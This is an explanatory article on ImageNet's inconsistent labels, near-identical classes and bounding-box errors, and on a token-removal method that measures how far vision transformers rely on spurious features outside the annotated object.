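# Inconsistent labels, near-identical classes and spurious features in ImageNet

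## How ImageNet got its classes and labels, and what a spurious feature is

ImageNet-1k contains about 1.4 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes of animals, plants, foods, tools, vehicles and a few kinds of landscape. Researchers use it to train and test image classifiers, programs that assign a class to a photograph. It was the dataset of a competition that began in 2010, and its list of classes has stayed the same since 2012. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), written by the competition's organisers, reports 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers keep the test labels hidden, so most researchers report results on the validation set, which has 50 images per class.

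Some of ImageNet's labels are wrong or inconsistent, and some of its classes look almost the same. Several groups of researchers suspect that these faults lead classifiers to rely on the wrong parts of an image, and so to fail on images from other sources.

The usual measure of a classifier is top-1 accuracy, the share of images on which its highest-confidence answer *ŷ* equals the image label *y*. The label is the single class name that ImageNet-1k attaches to the whole image. The ImageNet competition ranked entries by a more lenient measure, top-5, which counts an image as correct if its label is among the classifier's five highest-confidence answers. The dataset became famous in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet cut the best top-5 error to 16%, from around 25% the year before (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024, *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*).

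*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-1k is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, and that most researchers still compute it with the 2012 labels. On those labels, the four supervised models in its comparison (classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet's own labels) score between 86.5% and 91.3%. By the paper's count, about 12% of the labels are wrong, which is more than twice the 4.8-point gap between the best and worst of the four. Newer test sets such as ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R use new pictures but keep the class list, so any faults in the list affect them too.

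### Where the classes came from

The classes come from WordNet, a lexical database of English. WordNet groups synonyms into "synsets", one for each concept, and arranges the synsets in a hierarchy in which a greyhound is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal. The full ImageNet project aimed to illustrate a large part of this hierarchy and eventually covered 21,841 synsets. The competition needed a smaller set, so its organisers first drew synsets at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. They changed 321 classes in 2011, when they added a task that required locating the object, because classes like "New Zealand beach" are hard to locate within a picture. In 2012 they swapped in 90 dog breeds, which is why the list now has 120 breeds.

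The classes were selected so that none is an ancestor of another in WordNet, which means "dog" and "whippet" cannot both be on the list. Russakovsky and colleagues describe this as ensuring "no overlap between synsets", but the rule only concerns WordNet's hierarchy and still allows a good deal of overlap in photographs. Two synsets on different branches may mean the same thing in ordinary speech, and neighbouring synsets may describe things that look alike. An object and its part may also both be classes, as "computer keyboard" and "space bar" are.

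### How an image got its label

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, went back over the labelling procedure to see what kinds of error it would let through. With the details that the organisers supply, it ran like this:

1. A class name became a search query. The ImageNet team sent each synonym in the synset to several image search engines, added words from the parent synset ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"), and repeated the queries in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.
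2. The query returned candidate images. Every one of them already had a proposed label at this point, namely the class that the team had searched for.
3. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a description of that one class, a link to Wikipedia and a grid of candidates. They ticked each image that contained an object of the class. Their instructions told them to tick such an image even if the scene was cluttered or the object partly hidden.
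4. An image entered the dataset if a convincing majority ticked it. The size of that majority varied by class, since people agree more readily on "cat" than on "Burmese cat".

At no step did anyone choose between two classes. The workers didn't know what the other classes were.

As a result, each image has a single label even when several would be correct. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph from the class "computer mouse" that also contains objects from at least 11 other classes, including a keyboard, a monitor, a printer and a desk. A worker who was asked whether it contained a computer mouse rightly ticked it. If the photograph had come from a search for "desk", a worker would have ticked it there too, and its label would be "desk". So the label mostly records which query found the picture. In the sample that Tsipras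 and colleagues studied, more than a fifth of the images contained objects from two or more classes.

The procedure therefore also never tested whether two classes differ. In WordNet, a "sunglass" is a convex lens for starting fires with the sun, but the ImageNet class filled up with pictures of sunglasses, and ImageNet-1k also has a class called "sunglasses". The Wikipedia links that workers saw for "laptop computer" and "notebook computer" overlapped.

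Tsipras and colleagues tested how much of this comes from careless workers and how much from the question they had to answer, using 10,000 validation images, ten per class. For each image they gathered about 14 possible labels from the guesses of ten models plus the ImageNet label, and asked new annotators the original yes-or-no question about each label separately. For nearly 40% of the images, annotators accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. Even when they saw only one object, they often accepted several names for it, sometimes as many as ten. The researchers then showed the most popular labels side by side and asked for one label per object, and annotators selected far fewer labels. The annotators were untrained in both rounds, so the change of question accounts for much of the difference.

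In their own quality check, the organisers found 5 errors in 1,500 test images, a precision of 99.7%. But if the checkers asked only whether the given label was acceptable, as the workers had, they would have missed most images that another label fitted as well or better.

### What a classifier learns from

A supervised classifier learns from pairs of an image and its label. For each training image, the network outputs 1,000 probabilities, one per class. The training procedure computes a loss, normally −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the image's label, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this over the whole training set many times. Nothing in the pair indicates which pixels the label refers to. With the photograph of the mouse, the loss falls if the network responds to the mouse, but also if it responds to the desk, as long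 as desks are more common in "computer mouse" images than in others.

ImageNet-1k also has bounding boxes, which are rectangles that workers drew around each instance of the labelled object in a separate exercise. The boxes were made for the competition's localisation task and cover every validation image but only about 40% of the training images. Standard classification training doesn't use them, so a badly drawn box cannot affect what the classifier learns, but it can mislead a researcher who later uses the box to judge what the classifier relies on.

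### Core and spurious features

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) gives the definitions that most of this literature uses. A core feature is a visual feature that is always part of the object's definition. A spurious feature is one that is likely to occur alongside the object but is not part of it. The paper's example is the fingers in pictures of a "band aid". For the class "computer keyboard", the keys are core, and the desk and mouse are spurious. The distinction depends on the class, so the same mouse is a core feature in an image labeled "computer mouse".

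Spurious features are a problem because they carry information about the class. Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier has to distinguish two equally common classes, computer keyboards and typewriter keyboards, and identifies each correctly 90% of the time from the keys and casing. A mouse is visible beside 80% of the computer keyboards and 5% of the typewriter keyboards, independently of how clear the keys are. The best rule on these images is to answer "computer keyboard" whenever there is a mouse and to go by the keys and casing otherwise. This rule gets 98% of the computer keyboards and 85.5% of the typewriter keyboards right, or 91.75% overall, compared with 90% without using the mouse.

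In photographs from another source, where a mouse lies next to half of the keyboards of either kind, the same classifier's rule now correctly labels 95% of the computer keyboards but only 45% of the typewriter keyboards, or 70% overall. A classifier that ignored the mouse would still label 90% correctly. Training favours the classifier that uses the mouse because the loss is computed on photographs from the first source.

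Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe this using two kinds of test. An i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test uses new images drawn in the same way as the training images. An o.o.d. ("out of distribution") test uses images that differ systematically from them. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the first kind of test and fails on the second. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the positions. A rule based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would have fitted the training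 pictures, and no i.i.d. test could have shown which of the three the network had learned.

The white-pixel rule relies on size, which is a property of the moon, so it isn't spurious in the way that a rule based on the background is. But it still fails when sizes vary. Relying on core features makes good generalisation more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

ImageNet's validation set is close to an i.i.d. test, but not exactly one. The organisers collected its images with the same procedure as the training images, but up to three years later, which left some odd differences. Kisel and colleagues found that 34 of the 50 validation images of "planetarium" show one building in Buenos Aires, which also appears many times in the training set. A classifier that recognised only that building would score 68% on the class. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) asked whether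 the field had begun to overfit to the quirks of the labelling procedure. The validation set is poorly suited to testing this because it shares those quirks.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure with 10,000 new Flickr images from the original period, using the original instructions to workers. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% across a wide range of models, with the best going from about 83% to 72%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the researchers could recover nearly the old scores by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder. A classifier that used only core features would also do worse on harder images, so the drop doesn't show that the models relied on spurious features. Showing reliance on a spurious feature requires changing that feature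 while leaving the object alone.

Tsipras and colleagues discuss ImageNet images labelled "pickelhaube", the spiked Prussian helmet, that also show a more prominent "military uniform". Annotators name the uniform as the main object, but models still answer "pickelhaube". The researchers suggest that models have probably learned a bias particular to ImageNet, where uniforms often occur in pickelhaube images but helmets seldom occur in uniform images. This explanation seems right but incomplete. A model could get the same answers by finding the helmet and having learned that the helmet takes priority, in which case it would be using a core feature to follow an arbitrary labelling habit.

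### The claim about ImageNet's faults

The claim that annotation faults and class overlap contribute to this kind of reliance appears in Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*. They measured how strongly three classifiers depended on regions outside the bounding box, and then looked through several hundred images with high scores for common causes. Two of the causes they list have to do with what is in the photograph: other objects that go with the labelled one, and objects too small to make out. The rest concern the dataset's annotations and classes, and they come to three separate claims:

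- **Inaccurate boxes.** Some boxes miss the object, cover only part of it or take in unrelated parts of the image. Kang and colleagues write that such inconsistencies "can mislead models into associating predictions with irrelevant features".
- **Inconsistent annotation of one class.** In one image of "rapeseed" the box surrounds a few plants, and in another it surrounds the entire field. Kang and colleagues put this under the same heading as the inaccurate boxes, but here each box may be defensible and the fault lies in the lack of a common rule.
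- **Near-identical classes.** "Computer keyboard" and "typewriter keyboard" contain very similar objects against similar backgrounds. According to the paper, this can cause models to rely on features that aren't unique to one class and so to generalise less well.

The first two claims are problematic as worded because the classifiers were never given the boxes. Kang and colleagues partly allow for this elsewhere in the paper, cautioning that their scores measure reliance on whatever lies outside the annotated region, which is a proxy for reliance on spurious features. The third claim does not have this problem, since overlapping classes put conflicting image labels into the training data. For all three, the paper's evidence comes from inspecting models after training. Kang and colleagues did not correct the boxes or merge the classes and then retrain to see whether the reliance went away.

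## Measuring how far a model relies on what lies outside the box

Kang and colleagues delete one small patch of a photograph, measure how far the classifier's confidence in the right answer drops, then restore the patch and repeat with the next one. If the drops are larger outside the bounding box than inside it, the classifier bases much of its answer on something other than the annotated object. The peer-reviewed study appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2026.

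### One token at a time

The method is designed for vision transformers (ViTs), neural networks that cut an image into square patches and turn each patch into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. A series of self-attention layers, in which each token can use information from every other, then processes the tokens and produces a probability for each class. The model in this study, ViT-B/16, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16, which gives 196 tokens.

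For each image, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the complete image through the model and record *p*, the probability that the model gives to the true class.
2. Remove token *k*, run the other 195 tokens through the model and record the new probability, *p*₋ₖ.
3. Compute the influence of token *k*, which is *z*ₖ = *p* − *p*₋ₖ.
4. Put token *k* back and repeat for the next one, until all 196 have an influence.

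This takes 197 passes through the model per image, and Kang and colleagues name the computing cost as one of the method's two main limitations. The other is that it needs annotations, because the next step is to sort the tokens into those inside the bounding box and those outside it. Two ratios then compare the groups. With *n*ᵢₙ tokens inside the box and *n*ₒᵤₜ outside, the Average Token Spuriosity Index is

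A-TSI = (sum of *z*ₖ outside ÷ *n*ₒᵤₜ) ÷ (sum of *z*ₖ inside ÷ *n*ᵢₙ)

and the Maximum Token Spuriosity Index is

M-TSI = (largest *z*ₖ outside) ÷ (largest *z*ₖ inside).

A value below 1 means the tokens inside the box have more influence, on average or at the maximum, than those outside. A value of 1 means the influence is equal, and a value above 1 means the tokens outside have more. Kang and colleagues interpret values above 1 as a sign of spurious correlations, and higher values as a sign of stronger ones.

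The two indices can disagree about the same image. Suppose a photograph of a computer keyboard has 40 tokens inside the box, with an average influence of 0.002 and a maximum of 0.01. The 156 tokens outside have an average of 0.001, but one of them shows a mouse, and removing it lowers the model's confidence by 0.05. The image then has a reassuringly low A-TSI of 0.5 but a worryingly high M-TSI of 5. The outside tokens also have nearly twice as much total influence as the inside ones (0.156 against 0.08), so an A-TSI below 1 doesn't mean that most of the evidence comes from the object.

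Kang and colleagues changed the definition of influence between versions of the paper. An earlier version, *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding*, takes the absolute value of *p* − *p*₋ₖ, so a token counts as influential whether removing it lowers or raises the model's confidence. The journal version keeps the sign. Tokens that count against the true class then lower the averages, and if they cancel out the others inside the box, the denominator of A-TSI approaches zero or turns negative, so a threshold of 1 means little. The absolute version avoids this, but it treats a distracting object that lowers the model's confidence as if the model had relied on it for the answer.

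A more basic limitation comes from removing tokens one at a time. If several tokens carry the same information, removing any one of them changes very little. A model that recognises a keyboard by its keys will lose little confidence when one patch of them is removed. In the invented example, the M-TSI would still be 5 even if removing all 40 keyboard tokens eliminated the model's confidence and removing the mouse never lowered it by more than 0.05.

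The score can also understate a model's reliance on the background. Removing any single patch of snow could have little effect on a model that recognises a ski slope by the snow, so a large, uniform background can get a low score even if the model depends on it completely.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge the underlying point mathematically by relating their measure to the Shapley value, a game-theory quantity that averages a token's contribution over all possible sets of other tokens. Up to a constant, the influence *z*ₖ is the first-order part of that value, which leaves out the interactions between tokens. They don't discuss what this means for objects with repeated parts.

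### Why they remove the token instead of painting it over

Researchers used to test a region's importance by painting it black or grey, or by blurring it. Painting a region isn't the same as removing it, because the model can react to a black square. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the resulting error missingness bias and measured it on 10,000 ImageNet validation images.

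They first tested a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on images with patches blacked out. Such networks slide small filters across the picture and need a complete grid of pixels, so patches can't simply be left out. As more of the image went black, the ResNet increasingly predicted a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which resemble a grid of black squares. This happened even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to the picture.

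Once a ViT has turned an image's patches into tokens, its later layers accept any number of them, so researchers can leave some out while the rest keep their position codes. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small ViT, it mostly kept its original answer even with large parts of the image gone. When the answer did change, it was usually to a related class.

That comparison changes both the type of network and the way of removing patches. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues also blacked out patches for the same ViT. It still did much better than the ResNet, and it did even better when they removed the tokens instead. So part of the advantage comes from the transformer and part from removing tokens.

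But painted patches can bias transformers too. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16, the same architecture that Kang and colleagues used, to find tumours in brain scans. The model correctly classified a complete scan as "tumor" but switched to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class on complete images and on images with randomly chosen patches blacked out. If blacking out patches introduced no bias, these frequencies would be about the same. Their remedy keeps the black patches and corrects the model's outputs with a fitted linear transformation.

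Sridhar and colleagues report that the bias depends strongly on how much of the image is missing. Kang and colleagues remove one of 196 tokens, about 0.5% of the image, so blacking it out might have done less damage than in the experiments above. Removing the token is still safer, because the effects they measure are also small. In one of their tests, removing the most influential token lowered the model's confidence by only 0.03 to 0.06 on average, and a black square could produce a spurious change of about that size.

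Kang and colleagues also claim that an image with a token removed stays within the model's "natural input space". This isn't obvious, because a classifier trained only on complete images has never processed a set of 195 tokens. The best support comes from Jain and colleagues, who retrained their ViT with half the patches missing from every training image and found that it responded to missing tokens in much the same way as before. This suggests that missing tokens had not disrupted the original model much.

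### The images and the models

Kang and colleagues ran the test on ImageNet's validation set. They excluded 11,221 images in which the box covers more than 160 of the 196 tokens, because so little is left outside the box to compare with. They divided the rest into 26,317 images that all three of their models classify correctly, called "correct" here, and 12,458 that at least one model gets wrong, called "missed". The supervised model may therefore have classified some of the "missed" images correctly.

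All three models are ViT-B/16s, but they were trained differently. One had ordinary supervised training on ImageNet's labels. The other two began with self-supervised training, which uses images without labels. DINO trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, and MAE ("masked autoencoder") learns to fill in missing parts of images. Both then need some training with labels before they can name a class. The methods date from 2020 to 2022, so the scores are for an older generation of classifiers.

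### What the scores show

The table gives the mean M-TSI for all images and by the number of tokens in the box, followed by the overall mean A-TSI. The first number in each cell is for the correct images and the second is for the missed ones.

| | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-TSI, all images | 0.64 / 0.94 | 0.35 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.84 |
| M-TSI, 1–40 tokens | 0.88 / 1.63 | 0.64 / 1.47 | 0.86 / 1.38 |
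| M-TSI, 41–80 tokens | 0.68 / 0.85 | 0.37 / 0.76 | 0.73 / 0.81 |
| M-TSI, 81–120 tokens | 0.62 / 0.57 | 0.30 / 0.45 | 0.67 / 0.53 |
| M-TSI, 121–160 tokens | 0.51 / 0.39 | 0.24 / 0.32 | 0.57 / 0.40 |
| A-TSI, all images | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.33 / 0.44 | 0.61 / 0.49 |

On the correct images, both indices have a mean below 1 for every model, so the most influential token usually lies in the box. Scores vary widely between images. For the supervised model, M-TSI has a standard deviation of 0.76, larger than its mean of 0.64, which for a ratio like this suggests many low scores and a few very high ones.

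DINO has the lowest score in almost every comparison. In the table, MAE's mean is lower only for the missed images with the smallest boxes (1.38 against 1.47). DINO's mean M-TSI on the correct images is 0.35, about half that of the others, even though it has the same architecture and got the same images right. Kang and colleagues conclude that the training method affects how much a model relies on what lies outside the box, and they suggest that DINO's way of learning from another network mostly passes on robust features. Their conclusion seems right for these three models, but their explanation is only a conjecture, since the study has one model per training method and doesn't vary any part of the training separately.

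#### Small boxes

M-TSI falls as the box gets larger in every column of the table. Kang and colleagues take this to mean that M-TSI is better than A-TSI at detecting spurious correlations when the object is small. But some of the fall would appear even if the models made no use of the object. M-TSI compares the highest influence outside the box with the highest inside it, and the larger set tends to have the higher maximum. If the 196 influences were scattered over the image at random, the highest would be outside a box of 20 tokens 90% of the time, but outside a box of 140 tokens only 29% of the time.

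The mean of 0.88 for the supervised model's smallest boxes is therefore more reassuring than it looks, since scattering the influences at random would usually give a value above 1. For the same reason, a cutoff of 1 isn't equally strict for all objects. An M-TSI of 1.5 is unremarkable for a ball that occupies one token but would warrant a closer look for a cow that fills half the picture.

A-TSI doesn't have this problem because it uses averages, but on the correct images it still varies with box size, although Kang and colleagues describe it as consistent. For the supervised model, it rises from 0.37 for the smallest boxes to 0.64 for the largest, the opposite trend to M-TSI. A large box contains many tokens of little importance, such as the flank of an animal or a corner of background, which lower the average inside the box.

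#### Do correctly classified images score lower?

According to the paper, A-TSI and M-TSI are "generally lower across all token coverage groups" for correctly classified images, which suggests that models concentrate on relevant features when they get the answer right. The paper's averages support this for DINO, where correctly classified images have the lower mean on both indices in all four size groups. For the supervised model and MAE, however, overall A-TSI is higher on correctly classified images than on misclassified ones (0.54 against 0.51 for the supervised model, 0.61 against 0.49 for MAE), and M-TSI is also higher when the box covers more than 80 tokens. Across both indices and all four size groups, correctly classified images score lower in four of the eight comparisons for the supervised model and three of the eight for MAE.

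For these two models, a large difference in M-TSI remains for small objects, and it shifts the overall average. Small boxes must also be more common among the missed images, because the overall averages would not be possible otherwise. Weighting the four size groups equally reduces the gap in M-TSI between missed and correct images from 0.30 to 0.19 for the supervised model and from 0.16 to 0.07 for MAE.

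The meaning of a high M-TSI on a misclassified image is also unclear, because the paper defines influence for correctly classified images, as a change in the probability of the true class. If a model labels a typewriter keyboard as a computer keyboard, the same formula measures which tokens support "typewriter keyboard", not which ones led to the wrong prediction. A better test would have compared each model's correct predictions with its own mistakes and measured influence on the predicted class.

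The same difficulty affects the finding that scores are highest when the model's confidence is low. Among the missed images, the supervised model's mean M-TSI is 1.13 when its confidence is below 25%, compared with 0.77 when it is between 50% and 75%. The other two models show a similar drop. Kang and colleagues infer that a model relies more on the background when its confidence is low. They may be right, but a small object could also cause both the low confidence and the high score. Above 75% confidence, M-TSI rises slightly again for all three models.

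#### The classes with the highest scores

Averaging M-TSI over the correct images of each class brings out some extreme cases. Three classes are at the top for all three models:

| | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space bar | 4.99 | 3.69 | 2.56 |
| Puck | 3.84 | 3.26 | 3.09 |
| Ping-pong ball | 3.35 | 4.83 | 3.18 |

For the supervised model, the most influential token outside the box around a space bar has on average five times the influence of the most influential token inside it. The scores drop sharply after these three classes, and the fourth-highest class has an M-TSI of about 2 or less for each model. "Rapeseed" is the only other class in the top ten for all three models, with scores of 1.45 to 1.75. Five more classes appear in two of the lists, including "basketball", "volleyball" and "alp".

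Kang and colleagues see the recurring classes as a sign of systematic problems in the dataset. This is convincing for the correct images, since three models with different training are unlikely to share the same peculiarities by accident. The missed images give much weaker support. Their highest class averages are larger, up to 7.73 for "cockatoo" with MAE, but no class is in the top ten of all three models. Classes have only about 12 missed images on average, and distinctive animals such as the cockatoo and the zebra, which are both on the lists, probably have fewer. With so few images, one whose box contains almost no influence can determine the class average.

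Some of the individual images are more persuasive than the averages. In several, the most influential tokens cover a watermark, which isn't part of the definition of any of these classes, so the index has detected a spurious feature in the strict sense. In others, the supervised model relies on the surroundings while DINO and MAE use the object itself, so a model doesn't have to use the background in those images.

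### Checks against other measures

A bounding box is a crude outline. To test whether that matters, Kang and colleagues recomputed both indices for 12,419 of the validation images, replacing the box with a segmentation mask, which traces the shape of the object. In most cases the result changed by less than 0.05. M-TSI tended to go up a little and A-TSI to go down. The differences were larger where the box includes much more than the object, as with thin, sparse or diagonal objects.

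The direction of these changes follows from the formulas. If the mask lies entirely within the box, switching from the box to the mask can only move tokens from inside to outside. The maximum inside can't rise and the maximum outside can't fall, so with positive influences M-TSI can't go down. A-TSI usually falls because background tokens of little influence no longer dilute the inside average. The check shows that loosely drawn boxes make little difference to a typical score. It is less informative about the few very high scores that led Kang and colleagues to their diagnosis, because the difference can still be large in those images. They also found that some masks and boxes reflect different interpretations of what the class refers to.

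In another check, they added random noise to the image instead of removing tokens. They took 4,375 images from 20 classes for which Singla and Feizi had marked the core features, and added noise either to the core region only or to everything else. The "noise spuriosity index" is the confidence lost with noise outside the core region divided by the confidence lost with noise inside it, and values above 1 again suggest reliance on spurious features. They then counted how often this index fell on the same side of 1 as M-TSI and A-TSI for the same image. M-TSI agreed with it on 62.9% of images for the supervised model, 77.3% for DINO and 67.0% for MAE, and A-TSI agreed on 59.5%, 79.5% and 65.8%.

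Kang and colleagues regard this as broadly consistent, but the agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how many images each method flags. If two unrelated methods each flagged a random 20% of the images, they would agree on 68% of them, mostly on images that neither flagged. The figures don't rule out a real connection, and the two methods measure somewhat different things, since one disturbs a whole region at once and the other removes a single patch. For the supervised model, though, the methods disagree on more than a third of the images, so a score above 1 on a single image shouldn't be given much weight.

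The researchers also compared their method with GradCAM, which uses a network's gradients to highlight the regions behind an answer. Scores computed from GradCAM's highlights correlated weakly, if at all, with those from token removal (−0.01 to 0.33). To test which method picks more important tokens, the researchers masked the top 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20 tokens according to each and measured how much the model's confidence fell. It fell more with token removal's choices in every case. This test favors token removal, which ranks tokens by how much confidence the model loses without them, nearly the same quantity that the test measures. None of these comparisons included a case with a known right answer, such as a model deliberately trained to rely on a particular background object.

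### Four proposed causes

To explain the high scores, Kang and colleagues inspected images with high scores, mainly a high M-TSI, together with maps of the tokens' influence. They list four causes:

- Label inconsistency, which takes in both inaccurate boxes and classes boxed by different rules, such as rapeseed.
- Secondary objects that usually accompany the labelled one. In several sports classes, the models focus on the player. Uniforms and helmets have a similar effect.
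- A small area of interest. A ping-pong, tennis or rugby ball may occupy a single token, and the model has to infer the class from the rest of the scene.
- Class similarities, as in a set of four photographs, some labelled "typewriter keyboard" and the others "space bar", with almost identical objects and backgrounds.

All four causes are plausible, and the examples fit them. But Kang and colleagues identified them by inspecting images, without running an experiment that varies one cause at a time or counting how many images each cause applies to. They also selected the images for their high scores and don't report how common the four causes are among images with low scores. If a quarter of all ImageNet photographs contain a secondary object, then finding that a quarter of the high-scoring photographs do too would not explain their high scores.

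An inaccurate box can only distort M-TSI. Secondary objects and similar classes affect the photographs and image labels that the model learned from, so they could produce a real dependence on spurious features. Small objects could do both. They raise M-TSI by chance, and a model may also learn to rely on the table and the players if the ball is barely visible.

"Space bar" shows how hard it is to separate the causes after the fact. The bar is a small part of the picture, the keys around it are secondary objects that nearly always accompany it, and the photographs closely resemble those of the keyboard classes. Any of these could raise the score, but how much each contributes is unclear from the score of 4.99. Pucks and ping-pong balls are also very small, so size is the one condition that all three of the highest-scoring classes share. Natural next steps would have been to compare them with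 other objects that fill equally few tokens and to crop the photographs so that the ball or the bar fills more tokens. Neither would have required training a new model.

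## Inaccurate boxes and inconsistent annotation of one class

ImageNet's organisers added bounding boxes in 2011 for the localisation task. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the task was meant to test whether algorithms learn the appearance of the object rather than its context. Kang and colleagues use the boxes for much the same purpose, so errors in the boxes affect their scores.

### How workers drew and checked the boxes

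Su, Deng and Fei-Fei (2012), in *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Visual Object Detection*, describe the procedure. It divided the work on each image among Mechanical Turk workers, who first had to read a set of rules and pass a short test:

1. A worker drew a box around one instance of the object, as tightly as possible but including every visible part.
2. Another worker accepted or rejected the box. If it was rejected, someone had to draw a new one.
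3. A third worker looked for instances that still had no box. If there were any, the image went back to the first step.

To catch careless checkers, the researchers mixed in some images with known answers. At least three workers had approved each of the good boxes in these images, and nobody had objected. The researchers made the bad boxes by distorting good ones.

In a trial on 2,000 images, the checkers accepted only 62.2% of the 6,861 boxes that workers drew. The researchers then inspected the finished boxes and judged 99.2% of them accurate. The rest were slightly off. A box around a basketball hoop was too loose, one around a bed left out a leg, and one around a bottle included some space above it. Every box overlapped the correct one by at least half.

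If the same 0.8% error rate held for the 64,058 boxes in the validation set, about 500 of them would be inaccurate. That is compatible with Kang and colleagues finding bad boxes among the high-scoring images they inspected, since a bad box is one possible cause of a high score.

The true error rate may well be higher, though. The trial covered ten categories, including "bear", "bird" and "bottle". Nine of the ten begin with the letter b, so the researchers probably didn't pick them for their difficulty. It's usually obvious where a bear ends and what counts as one bear. For some of ImageNet's classes, neither is obvious. The control images could not reveal this kind of problem, because the good ones came from images on which workers agreed and the bad ones differed from them only in where the box was.

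### What a bad box does to the score

Suppose that only three tokens in a photograph of a computer keyboard have any influence on a classifier's answer. Two are on the keyboard, with influences of 0.10 and 0.04, and one is on the desk, with 0.05. M-TSI divides the highest influence outside the box by the highest inside it, so the score depends on where the worker drew the box:

| Box | Highest inside | Highest outside | M-TSI |
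|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Misses the strongest keyboard token | 0.04 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| Surrounds the patch of desk instead | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Takes in both keyboard and desk | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The model and the image are the same in every row. In two rows, a model that relies mainly on the keyboard gets a score above 1, which Kang and colleagues would interpret as a sign of spurious correlations. By contrast, the box that includes the desk would give a score of 0 even to a model that relied entirely on the desk.

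A correct box would also give a score of 2.5 if the model relied on the desk, with an influence of 0.10 there and at most 0.04 on the keyboard. Someone therefore has to look at the image to tell whether the model or the box is wrong.

Small errors in a box can have large effects because M-TSI depends on only two tokens. The box that left out a leg of the bed would be harmless for most models, but not for one whose most influential token was on that leg. This fits the earlier comparison with segmentation masks, where most scores barely changed and a few changed a lot.

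### The case of rapeseed

Kang and colleagues illustrate inconsistent annotation with rapeseed, a crop with yellow flowers. One image has a box around a few plants, and another has a box around the whole field. Workers were told to box one instance at a time, but the instructions don't make clear whether an instance of rapeseed is a plant or a field, and a box around a few plants fits neither reading.

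Boxing every plant in a field would have been impractical, and ImageNet's annotators can't have done it, because even the class with the most boxes has only 189 across its 50 validation images, or fewer than four per image on average. For their 2026 relabelling, Volkov and colleagues followed an explicit rule of drawing a single box around five or more instances of a class.

For example, suppose that a field covers 140 of the 196 tokens, that a model uses only the plants, and that its most influential token is equally likely to be anywhere in the field. If the box surrounds the whole field, M-TSI is always below 1. If the box surrounds only 20 tokens of plants in the foreground, the most influential token lies outside it 86% of the time (120 out of 140). M-TSI is then above 1, which suggests a spurious feature even though the token shows rapeseed.

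Kang and colleagues add to the problem by excluding images with very large boxes. They exclude a photograph filled by a rapeseed field if the worker boxed the field, but keep it if the worker boxed a few plants. The remaining images are therefore more likely to have artificially high scores.

So rapeseed's place among the highest-scoring classes for all three models is weak evidence that the models use spurious features. They might still use them to some extent, since fields tend to appear with sky and a horizon. One could check by redrawing the boxes for this class by a single rule and recalculating the scores. This would take little computation, because a token's influence doesn't depend on the box and wouldn't have to be measured again. Segmentation masks could also help where they exist. In an appendix, Kang and colleagues show examples in which the boxes cover the object inconsistently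 across images of the same class, while the masks follow a more consistent definition.

### When a box error can change a model

These problems cannot have affected what the three classifiers learned, since they never trained on boxes. Models that have to learn where things are, as in object detection and localisation, do train on boxes. Su and colleagues wanted every instance to have a box for such training, because only then can a learning algorithm treat everything outside the boxes as not the object.

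Inconsistent boxes like those for rapeseed would give a detector conflicting training signals. If the box in one image holds a few plants and the box in another holds the whole field, the detector would learn from the first that the plants behind the box are background, and from the second that similar plants are part of the object. To fit both images, it would have to find some other difference between them, such as how far away the plants are or whether they are in focus, which might have nothing to do with rapeseed. A model trained to predict the corners of a single box could also settle on a size between a few plants and a field, which would be wrong for both images.

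Kang and colleagues state that inaccurate boxes can mislead models, which is therefore true of detectors but not of the classifiers they studied. For those classifiers, a bad box doesn't change the model but distorts the index, which they caution is only a proxy.

That could change if the scores were used during training, as they suggest for future work. For example, training could make a model give less weight to tokens that are consistently spurious. If the boxes in a class regularly missed the most informative part of the object, the model would learn to give that part less weight.

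### Classes that change between training and validation

Unlike boxes, image labels are used to train every supervised classifier. A class's labels can be inconsistent too, sometimes between the training and validation sets.

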